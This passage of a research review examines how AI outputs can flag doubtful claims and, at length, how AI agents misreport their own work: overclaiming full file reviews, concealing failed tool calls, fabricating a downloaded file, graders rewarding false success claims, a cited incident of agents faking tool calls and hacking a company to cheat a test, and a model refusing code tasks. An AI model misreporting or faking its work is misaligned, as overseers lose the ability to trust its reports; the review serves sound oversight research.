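Precision also depends on how many claims are false to begin with. If *b* is the share of false claims, *r* the recall and *f* the share of true claims that the system flags by mistake, then:

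precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The best probe tested by Obeso and colleagues had *r* = 0.72 and *f* = 0.10. At those rates, precision is 64% if one claim in five is false, but only 13% if one in fifty is. A 50-claim report with one error would have about five false flags. As models make fewer mistakes, developers must therefore lower the false-flag rate to maintain the same precision.

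The system can highlight the flagged claims, list them, delete them or soften their wording. Deletion also removes true claims. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from one model's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. That works out to removing about 82% of the errors, but more than half of the deleted claims were true.

If the system explains why it flagged a claim, the explanation can only be as informative as the score behind it. For the growth figure, an accurate explanation would be "six of ten drafts gave a different number". The analyst can't tell from agreement between drafts that a filing failed to open.

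### False claims that every run repeats

The main errors that agreement methods miss are those that every run repeats, like the wrong staff number, and they are common. In the human checks by Zhang and colleagues, flagging claims that at least half of the runs contradicted would have caught 226 of the 373 errors, or 61%. Of the 147 it missed, about 91 had a contradiction rate below 20%, so the model repeated roughly a quarter of all the errors with little or no variation. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a stricter standard and a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. About 12% of that model's false answers were identical in all ten runs.

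The reverse error, doubting a true claim, is less harmful. Among the claims that at least half of the runs contradicted, 22.3% were true. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of these and found that in 40 the runs really did conflict, so the model had been unsure and happened to be right. More generally, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) write in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

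*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure. This could expose a guess that the model repeats, but it's less likely to help when the model has learned a falsehood or misreads the same column every time.

A probe could in principle detect doubt that never appears in the text, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a reason to use one, but their results give little sign of this. Of the 40% of claims that the probe rated most certain, 6.3% were false. Of the 78% of claims with a contradiction rate below 20%, 5.8% were false. Probes trained on web-search labels have a better chance of detecting such doubt, because those labels show whether a claim is false, not just whether it varies.

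### Checking claims against sources

A system that looks up the number of staff in the filing can catch the error no matter how often the model repeats it. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked claims in this way in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos about 30 public companies, using only official documents for the relevant quarter. An automated checker then compared 77,272 claims with the same documents. Before accepting a figure as evidence, it confirmed that the company, period, unit and accounting method matched. This step would expose a number taken from the wrong year's column.

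The checker gave each claim one of five labels. A claim is *verified* if the documents support it, *partially verified* if they support the main point but not every detail, *refuted* if they contradict it, and *unverified* if they don't show whether it is true. *Not applicable* covers content with no factual answer, such as an opinion about the company's prospects. In the loan paragraph, the checker might verify the revenue, refute the growth and staff figures, and leave the lawsuit unverified because the filing doesn't mention it.

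| Share of claims | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 47.4% | 37.3% | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| Partially verified | 26.6% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 37.4% |
| Not applicable | 19.1% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| Unverified | 5.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Refuted | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| **Memos with a refuted claim** | 36.9% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 41.1% |

Fewer than 2% of the claims were refuted, but about four in ten memos contained at least one refuted claim. Codex made about 63 claims per memo, so 68% of its memos would have contained at least one error if errors were spread evenly and independently. The actual figure was lower because the errors clustered, averaging three in each affected memo. In one memo about Home Depot, Codex wrote in three sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release listed it as 0.8%.

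Flagging only the refuted claims would give an overseer about one flag per memo or fewer. Adding the unverified claims brings the total to between four and six, which is still manageable to check. Leaving them out would be risky because, in the study, claims about events after the reporting period often ended up as unverified. The partially verified claims would add another 17 to 21 per memo, too many for the flags to save much work.

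People reviewed 200 of the "refuted" labels and confirmed 94%. Flag recall, the share of wrong claims that were flagged, is unknown because it depends on how many "verified" claims are wrong, and the paper has only placeholders for the results of its audit of those claims.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of claims that an automated checker had accepted. Experts reviewed 100 of these claims and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. None of the five was invented. Two, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Source checking can therefore miss errors in claims that almost match the source.

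Disagreement between two AI models helped identify doubtful claims. When the second model disputed claims that the first had accepted, 27.3% of those claims were wrong, compared with 2.2% of accepted claims chosen at random.

Finding the right source can also be difficult, because reports don't repeat a citation after every sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses a model to trace each uncited claim back to earlier sentences and apply their citations to it. In the paper's example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new solar cell, and the next sentence explains the improvement without a citation. The checker compares both sentences with that source. *DEER* doesn't check a later claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, because the report gives no source for it anywhere. A tool for overseers would need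 to flag such a claim.

If a model checking sources can't open a 2024 filing, it has to leave every figure from that filing unverified, and it can give the failure to open the file as the reason.

### Whether hedges match internal uncertainty

A model can also flag its own claims as it writes, with phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". Researchers call these hedges *faithful* if they match the model's internal confidence, which they usually measure by agreement across repeated runs. A second model rates how certain each sentence sounds, from 0 to 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual formula for one answer:

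faithfulness = 1 − average of |how certain the sentence sounds − internal confidence|

If the 12% growth appears in the summary without a hedge (1.0) and only 40% of runs match it, the gap is 0.6. Researchers compare models by averaging the scores across levels of internal confidence, so that a model can't score well merely because its confidence is high on most claims.

According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro across ten sets of questions, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging.

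Those scores are worse than they look. If internal confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. A model that gives every claim the same medium hedge scores 0.75, because the average gap between its stated and internal confidence is 0.25, but its hedges don't help the overseer choose which claim to check.

Training can improve the match between a model's hedges and its agreement with itself. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures this agreement, converts it into a suitable phrase and trains the model on the rewritten answers. Liu and colleagues instead reward a model for giving each sentence an accurate confidence score, and a second model then turns the scores into hedges. This improved the match from 0.60 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. But the target is still the model's agreement with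 itself, so a perfectly faithful model would state the wrong number of staff without a hedge if it gave that number consistently.

Models have more difficulty identifying doubtful claims in long answers. *UNCLE* (2025) tested ten models on the same facts in short and long answers and found that the models hedged less often in the long ones, where an overseer needs more guidance.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined the long reasoning that models write before they answer. How certain a step sounded correlated only weakly (0.16) with how consistently the model repeated that step, and more strongly (0.45) with a measure based on word probabilities. The researchers conclude that no single measure fully captures a model's uncertainty, so a score for how faithfully a model hedges depends partly on the measure used.

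They also compared ordinary models with versions trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered how certain Llama 3.1 8B sounded from 0.80 to 0.46, while a measure of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The model had learned to write more hesitations and self-corrections without becoming less sure. An overseer who treats every "wait, let me check" in this reasoning as a sign of doubt would spend time on steps that the model had no particular doubt about.

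## Whether models report what they did not check

The statement "I could not open the 2024 filing, so the revenue figure is unchecked" reports that the system tried to open a file and failed, whereas a confidence score would estimate how likely it is that revenue was $4 million.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a file reader. A log records each call and its result, so anyone with the log can check whether the agent opened a particular filing, whereas an overseer has no way to look up the true probability that a claim is wrong. The model receives the same results as text, so a list of the checks it skipped should be the easiest specific doubt for it to report accurately, even if its confidence scores are uninformative. In practice, agents often omit this list or claim checks they never made.

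### Five file reviews

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with their logs. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each of which ends in a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
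- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks, based on its list of open work (519 files)

All the tools worked, and each set of files was small enough for every commercial model to read at once. Agents were told to state how they had scoped the review. Each set contained between one and four planted defects, such as code that stored full payment card numbers. Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

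To measure coverage, software searched each log for text from the files. A file counted as *touched* if the model had received at least one line that appeared in no other file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and sorted the reports from incomplete runs into three groups. An *admission* discloses that the review was incomplete. An *omission* neither mentions the gap nor claims a full review. An *overclaim* claims that the agent read files in full when at least one of them was untouched.

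Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of those runs, 52.8% ended in an overclaim, 27.5% in an omission and 19.6% in an admission. Smyth and colleagues classify overclaims and omissions as misleading, and together these made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. That combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| | Runs with an untouched file | Of those: overclaim | Omission | Admission |
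|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
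| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files and reported reading them all in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of 221 files, wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample", and missed a defect in a file it had never opened. In another proof review, however, Opus 5 gave the kind of report an overseer needs, stating that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and naming a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

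Omissions are harder to judge than false claims. In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. Many readers would take that sentence to mean a full review. In a security audit, the same model listed the areas it had covered and didn't mention 25 unopened files, which some readers would accept as an ordinary statement of scope. The 52.8% figure for outright false claims is therefore firmer evidence than the 80.4% figure. An agent that has to write one page on the most serious risks may also have good reasons to skip files, as long as it doesn't claim to have read them.

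The measure of coverage is lenient because it counts a whole file as covered if a run included one line of it. Only 19.3% of runs included every line that the software could trace to a single file. Among runs that included at least one line of every file, 17.8% included less than half of those traceable lines. More claims would have counted as false under a stricter standard.

However, these rates don't describe everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing a Claude Opus model, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The judge labelled each incomplete run eight times and gave the same label every time for 91.1% of them, so its labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

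### Missed defects

The planted defects show what an overseer can lose by trusting a false report.

| | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.4% |
| Omission | 213 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed failed to report defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Much of that gap comes from the agents not reading the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not.

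Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. The result therefore doesn't show that admitting gaps goes with careless work. A fair test would compare agents that admitted gaps with agents that overclaimed, on the same task and at the same level of coverage.

An admission is also more useful to an overseer. Someone who learns that 113 proofs are unread can read them, send the agent back or delay the decision. A report that the agent checked every proof gives them no reason to do any of this. Of the 1,702 defects that agents missed, 993 were in runs with misleading reports and 367 were in runs that admitted a gap. The other 342 were in runs that had touched every file, so a list of untouched files would have been empty.

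### Handing the reading to subagents

An agent can split a large job among *subagents*, copies of a model that each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by giving six Claude and GPT models the same five tasks and telling them either to use subagents or to work alone. Each condition had 600 runs.

| | Working alone | Using subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
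| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an untouched file | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Misleading reports, among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents improved the reviews and made misleading reports less common overall, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was still incomplete, agents almost never said so, and the number of admissions fell from 66 to 12.

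This is likely because the main agent sees only what its subagents report. If a subagent skips three files but reports a complete job, the main agent has to inspect the subagent's log to discover the omission. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The remaining gaps were probably also smaller and easier to overlook, so the higher rate of misleading reports doesn't show that using subagents makes a given gap more likely to go unreported.

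### When a file will not open

Nothing prevented the agents in OverclaimBench from doing the work, whereas the loan analyst's filing would not open. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles of this kind. In the simplest type, the researchers told agents that an attached file contained all the necessary information, but had disabled the tool for reading it. An agent reporting accurately would say that it could not open the file. The table shows how often agents failed to disclose each obstacle.

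| Obstacle | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file does not work | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the answer | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is in the same folder | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| The file does not exist online | 60.7% | 0% |

The third row counts only cases where the agent answered from the similar file without saying so. In the last row, agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the download in 45% of cases, on average.

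The agents left out information that was in their logs. In one medical task, an agent's program printed that it had found no dose, and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

An agent can also stop before it has enough evidence, even when nothing blocks it. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, gave search agents 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three conditions. Another model tracked whether the search results supported each condition. The most accurate agent without added help, Tongyi DeepResearch, got 56.7% of the questions right. In 52.1% of cases, it gave an answer even though at least one condition had no support or conflicted with the evidence.

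Tongyi DeepResearch gave a correct answer that it had not fully verified on 19.1% of the questions. The study measures missing checks, not whether the final answer disclosed them, and its results can't be compared directly with OverclaimBench.

An agent's statement that it has done enough may be weak evidence that it has. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they went on to choose the best product. On the hardest tasks, all 50 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol ended on the first of 88 pages of results.

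### How often a claim of completion is false

Most of these percentages cover only work known to be incomplete. An overseer starts with the report and instead needs to know what share of reports claiming completion are false.

In OverclaimBench, 409 reports falsely claimed a full review. Only 366 runs touched every file, so at most 366 reports could have made the claim truthfully, and at least 53% of the claims were false. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long cases handled on behalf of patients, provides a more direct figure. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not achieved everything required.

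The rate is much lower where agents usually succeed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by saying that a refund had gone through. About 7% of all success claims were false if every successful conversation also ended with one, and more if some did not.

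Advani's figure also covers a wider range of errors. The study compared the closing message with the final state of the database, so it could count an agent that issued the wrong refund together with one that issued none, though only the second reported an action it never took. OverclaimBench avoids this problem by checking only whether the agent did what it reported.

False claims of success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking. False claims made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. Agents may make fewer false claims when the customer can check, but Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind and doesn't treat the difference as proof.

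A smaller case study shows how difficult such comparisons can be. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of software repairs on a platform for AI agents. For four of them, the check did not find the repair in the named file. In two cases, the relevant code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a folder that the checking program had not searched. They could not reproduce the fourth failure. One of the researchers also operates the account that made the announcements, so the study is weak evidence of how often AI models misreport repairs.

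### What developers measure

Developers now test for this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or safety reports, published with its Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports were misleading. Both results can be right because the tests use different tasks, but an overseer can't assume that a low rate on one kind of summary applies to another.

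Reviews of real use have found similar problems. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's examination of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, which shares a system card with Fable 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that needed almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. This figure doesn't show how often users receive inaccurate reports, because it is a percentage of the episodes rather than of all sessions.

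Newer models aren't always more honest than older ones. Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state things it had judged false. This is different from claiming to have made a check that was never made, but both make a model's statements less reliable.

### Does training reward the appearance of completion?

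Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because training rewards reports that look complete. A grader that sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent finished the review, and may mark down a report that admits a gap. Falsely claiming to have finished saves little work on a short task but far more on a task with 519 files.

Some evidence supports this account. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and that OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Advani's experiments show how a grader could make this mistake. Language models judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. When two agents had both failed and only one admitted it, the judges tended to rate that one as less successful. Their AUROC for telling false claims of success from admitted failures was between 0.18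 and 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An agent trained on such judgements would be rewarded more for claiming success than for admitting failure.

In *DecepEval* (2026), agents misreported more often when instructions pressed them to deliver or warned of a penalty for an honest report. But agents also misreport without such pressure. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave two small open models tasks that they could not complete as instructed. Removing an instruction not to give up left the rate of false completion reports at 57.9% for Gemma 3 12B and lowered it only from 80.9% to 73.6% for Qwen3-8B. These results are consistent with the tendency to misreport coming from training, but they don't prove it.

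Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This is evidence against a more innocent explanation, that agents lose track of what they have read during long tasks. If that were the main cause, false claims should be rarer when an agent has skipped nearly everything. Poor tracking could still explain some cases, especially when subagents did the reading.

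Agents can also misreport checks on files they did open. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

Training could also produce overclaiming without ever rewarding a false report. If training tasks are so easy that agents always do the work they report, training can't distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model could learn simply to claim completion, and its reports would be accurate until it faced a longer task. Developers would then need harder training tasks, whereas giving graders access to the log would help if they were rewarding false reports.

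Existing comparisons don't settle the question. In the study by Ko and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained with rewards, ignored a condition entirely in 33% of cases, compared with 55% for a smaller model that had only been prompted to search. But it asserted without evidence that a condition was met in 20% of cases, compared with 7% for the smaller model. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a separate finding that search agents trained with rewards answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Neither result compares the same model before and after training. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that also reads the log, and then count each copy's false reports.

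### Asking for honesty and rewarding it

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess or simulate results and to report any problem promptly, the share of runs in which the model hid the problem fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2, and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5.

The required answer format matters too. Many of the tasks demanded a choice from a list or a fixed data structure, which left no obvious place for a warning. Removing that requirement lowered the rate by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. A bank whose system must fill in a form with a box for revenue could reduce the risk by adding a box for "could not check".

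OpenAI gave models impossible tasks in training and rewarded them for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues think this kind of training probably explains why GPT-5 always disclosed that a file didn't exist online. However, GPT-5 hid the other four obstacles in 42.5% to 75% of cases. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

These results suggest that learning to report that a task is impossible doesn't transfer well to reporting skipped work, such as 85 files the model could have opened. Smyth and colleagues therefore recommend comparing reports with full logs when testing whether training has made completion claims more accurate. The results don't show that the training failed, because nobody has tested the same models without it.

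### Detecting a false report

Asking a second model to judge the work, a common safeguard, did poorly in Advani's study. None of the judges reached an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real ones, even when they saw the full task requirements. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's flags were wrong. The classifier also needed examples from the right field, since its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it moved between airline and retail tasks.

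Xu and colleagues trained a probe on a model's internal activity at several steps of a task to estimate the risk that the final report would falsely claim the task was complete. For three small open models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judges.

The test makes detection easier than it would be in practice. Every false report came from a task that the agent could not complete as instructed, while many of the accurate reports came from tasks where everything worked. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting that a tool had failed. It is harder to tell a false report from an honest one after the same failure, and the overall AUROC doesn't measure this separately.

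Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct reports. When the estimated risk passed 50%, the system told the agent to review its evidence and disclose any failure or substitute source. Across two models and three sets of instructions, the average rate of false reports fell from about 57% to 16%. When the instructions already included a request for honesty, the rate fell from 37.7% to 14.0% for Gemma and from 33.1% to 9.8% for Qwen. Some of the improvement may come from repeatedly telling the agent to review its evidence, regardless of the estimated risk. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

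### Building the list from the log

Software can also produce the list of skipped checks without relying on the agent's account. For the loan summary, it would work in four steps:

1. Before the run, the bank lists the documents that the summary should rest on, such as three annual filings and a court record.
2. During the run, software outside the agent's control records every tool call and what it returned.
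3. After the run, the software marks each document as read, partly read, failed to open or never tried.
4. The system links each claim to its document and prints a warning wherever the document is missing.

The first three steps don't require a language model's judgement, and OverclaimBench already measures coverage in much the same way. The fourth can introduce mistakes because a model usually has to decide which document supports which claim. Together, the steps would produce the sentence about the unopened filing whether or not the agent chose to write it.

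The closest tested remedy gives such a list to the agent instead of the overseer. Ko and colleagues built LiveLedger, which updates a table after each search to show which conditions have support, which conflict with the evidence and which remain unknown. The agent sees this table before its next step. The second column counts answers with at least one condition that the evidence did not support.

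| | Right answers | Answers not fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| with extra search steps | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| with LiveLedger | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% |
| with LiveLedger | 41.4% | 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| with LiveLedger | 58.9% | 51.4% |

The larger of OpenAI's two open models gained the most. Forcing the same model to keep searching reduced unverified answers almost as much, but it did little for accuracy and took about 27 more steps per question. LiveLedger made little difference for Tongyi DeepResearch, which was already the most accurate. Even in the best case, about half of the answers had an unsupported condition, so an overseer would still need to see the list.

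A list built from the log can show that text from a file reached the model, but not that the model used it properly. The log would show a successful check of the staff number in the loan summary, even though the number was wrong. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about 17% of the defects even after receiving every relevant line. The method also requires a complete list of what the agent should have read, which is easy to draw up for a folder of files but not for an open search of the web.

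The bank's software should record tool calls itself rather than accept a log that the agent can edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

A list of everything a model did not check can also be too long to use. In one planning task, Grok 4.6 left 413 of 519 files unopened, and an overseer with time for four checks can't do much with 413 warnings. The software would have to group the files or rank them by their importance to the decision, but the log alone doesn't show how important each file is. None of these studies tested whether giving an overseer a list built from the log led to a better decision.

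## Experiments that mark the doubtful parts of an answer

In the experiments below, people read answers in which some figures, words or reasoning steps had their own score or a mark as simple as a patch of colour. Unlike a confidence score for the whole answer, these showed which parts were doubtful, but not why. For example, a loan summary marked this way might show the revenue figure in red without mentioning the filing that could not be opened.

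### Coloured figures in a search tool

The largest gain comes from an early study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), which asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Its first experiment, with 90 people, showed why a warning might help. On four easy comparisons, people with an AI search tool were right about as often as people with an ordinary search engine and took about half the time. On the fifth, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task asked for the space with them folded down. Accuracy was 47% with the AI tool and 93% with the search engine. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again.

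In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, for two easy comparisons and then a hard one. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green.

| | No colour | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the hard comparison | 26% | 53% | 58% |
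| Questions asked, hard comparison | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Questions asked, per easy comparison | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Both colour schemes roughly doubled accuracy on the hard comparison and made no clear difference on the easy ones. The gain came from follow-up questions. Many people began by asking the tool for the complete comparison. Of those who did this on the hard task, 15 of 31 with colours then asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the easy task just before it, the figures were 5 of 24 with colours and 2 of 19 without. The colours therefore prompted checks mainly where a figure was likely to be wrong, though about half of the 31 still didn't check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) add in a later version of the paper that schemes with more than two colours worked less well in pilot tests.

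The experiment made the flags unusually accurate and the checks unusually easy. The researchers had put the correct measurements into the model's instructions for every question except the first one on the hard comparison. The model could copy those figures with high probability, and had to rely on its memory only for that first question. If a participant then asked a second question, the model had the correct measurements again. An analyst who asks an ordinary chatbot a second time may get the same wrong figure. The study is good evidence that many people will act on an accurate flag when a check takes one question, but it provides little evidence of how often word probabilities produce accurate flags.

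### Likely edits and improbable words

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which code to mark, while keeping the number of marks the same. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each did three short Python tasks, with ten minutes per task to repair faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex model. They did one task without marks, one with marks on the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities, and one with marks on code that a programmer would probably change.

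To predict those changes, the researchers first asked nine other programmers to repair the same code, six on each task. They marked the code that at least four of the six had changed. The two kinds of marks covered almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters across the three tasks.

| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
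| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the marks, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

With marks on likely edits, programmers finished significantly faster than with marks on improbable tokens, and they added significantly less code than with no marks. They also finished faster than with no marks, but that difference fell just short of significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden a larger effect, because 70% of programmers ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% when they saw likely edits.

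The marks on likely edits also changed what people edited. With marks, programmers altered 64.7% of the tokens that their predecessors had usually changed, compared with 46.5% without marks. Marks on improbable tokens had almost no such effect, with 26.1% altered, compared with 23.2% without marks.

One task, converting a number to base 7, shows why. The code added an extra zero to every result. The marks for likely edits covered only that zero, while the marks for improbable tokens covered words such as "if", "else" and "return", all of them correct. As in ordinary text, a correct token in code can be improbable, for example because a variable could have any of a dozen names.

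Spatharioti and colleagues got good results with the same kind of probability, but they coloured only measurements. A car's cargo space has one correct value, so a low probability is more likely to reflect doubt about the fact than a choice of wording. Whether a flag helps can therefore depend on both the signal used to set it and the type of content it marks.

The marks on likely edits are a best case, because they relied on six people repairing the code first, which isn't practical for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of the changes programmers make to AI-written code, but such records would leave out errors that programmers don't notice. Marks also can't cover code that is missing. Even good marks left some programmers unsure whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

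The researchers also showed the programmers a mock-up with one score for the whole piece of code. Most disliked it because it would not help them find errors, and one said they would throw the code away and start again if the score were low. This fits the argument that a single score supports only decisions about the whole answer, but the programmers never worked with such a score. Participants in the user study *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) had a similar preference, most often wanting reliability marked phrase by phrase. Their favourite design coloured every phrase, whereas the programmers wanted few marks. These preferences do not show which display leads to better decisions.

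### When accurate marks save little work

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether basing marks on expert judgement is enough to make them useful to professional translators. In the main task, 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no marks, while others saw marks on passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed, on passages that a trained error detector had picked out, or on words the translation model itself was unsure about.

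No kind of mark, including marks made by other professionals, made translators systematically faster. The effect depended on the language and the text. About two-thirds of the translators who had marks were slower on medical abstracts than in their later work without marks, some taking twice as long. The same share were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. With only three translators for each kind of mark in each language, differences between individuals could easily hide a moderate benefit.

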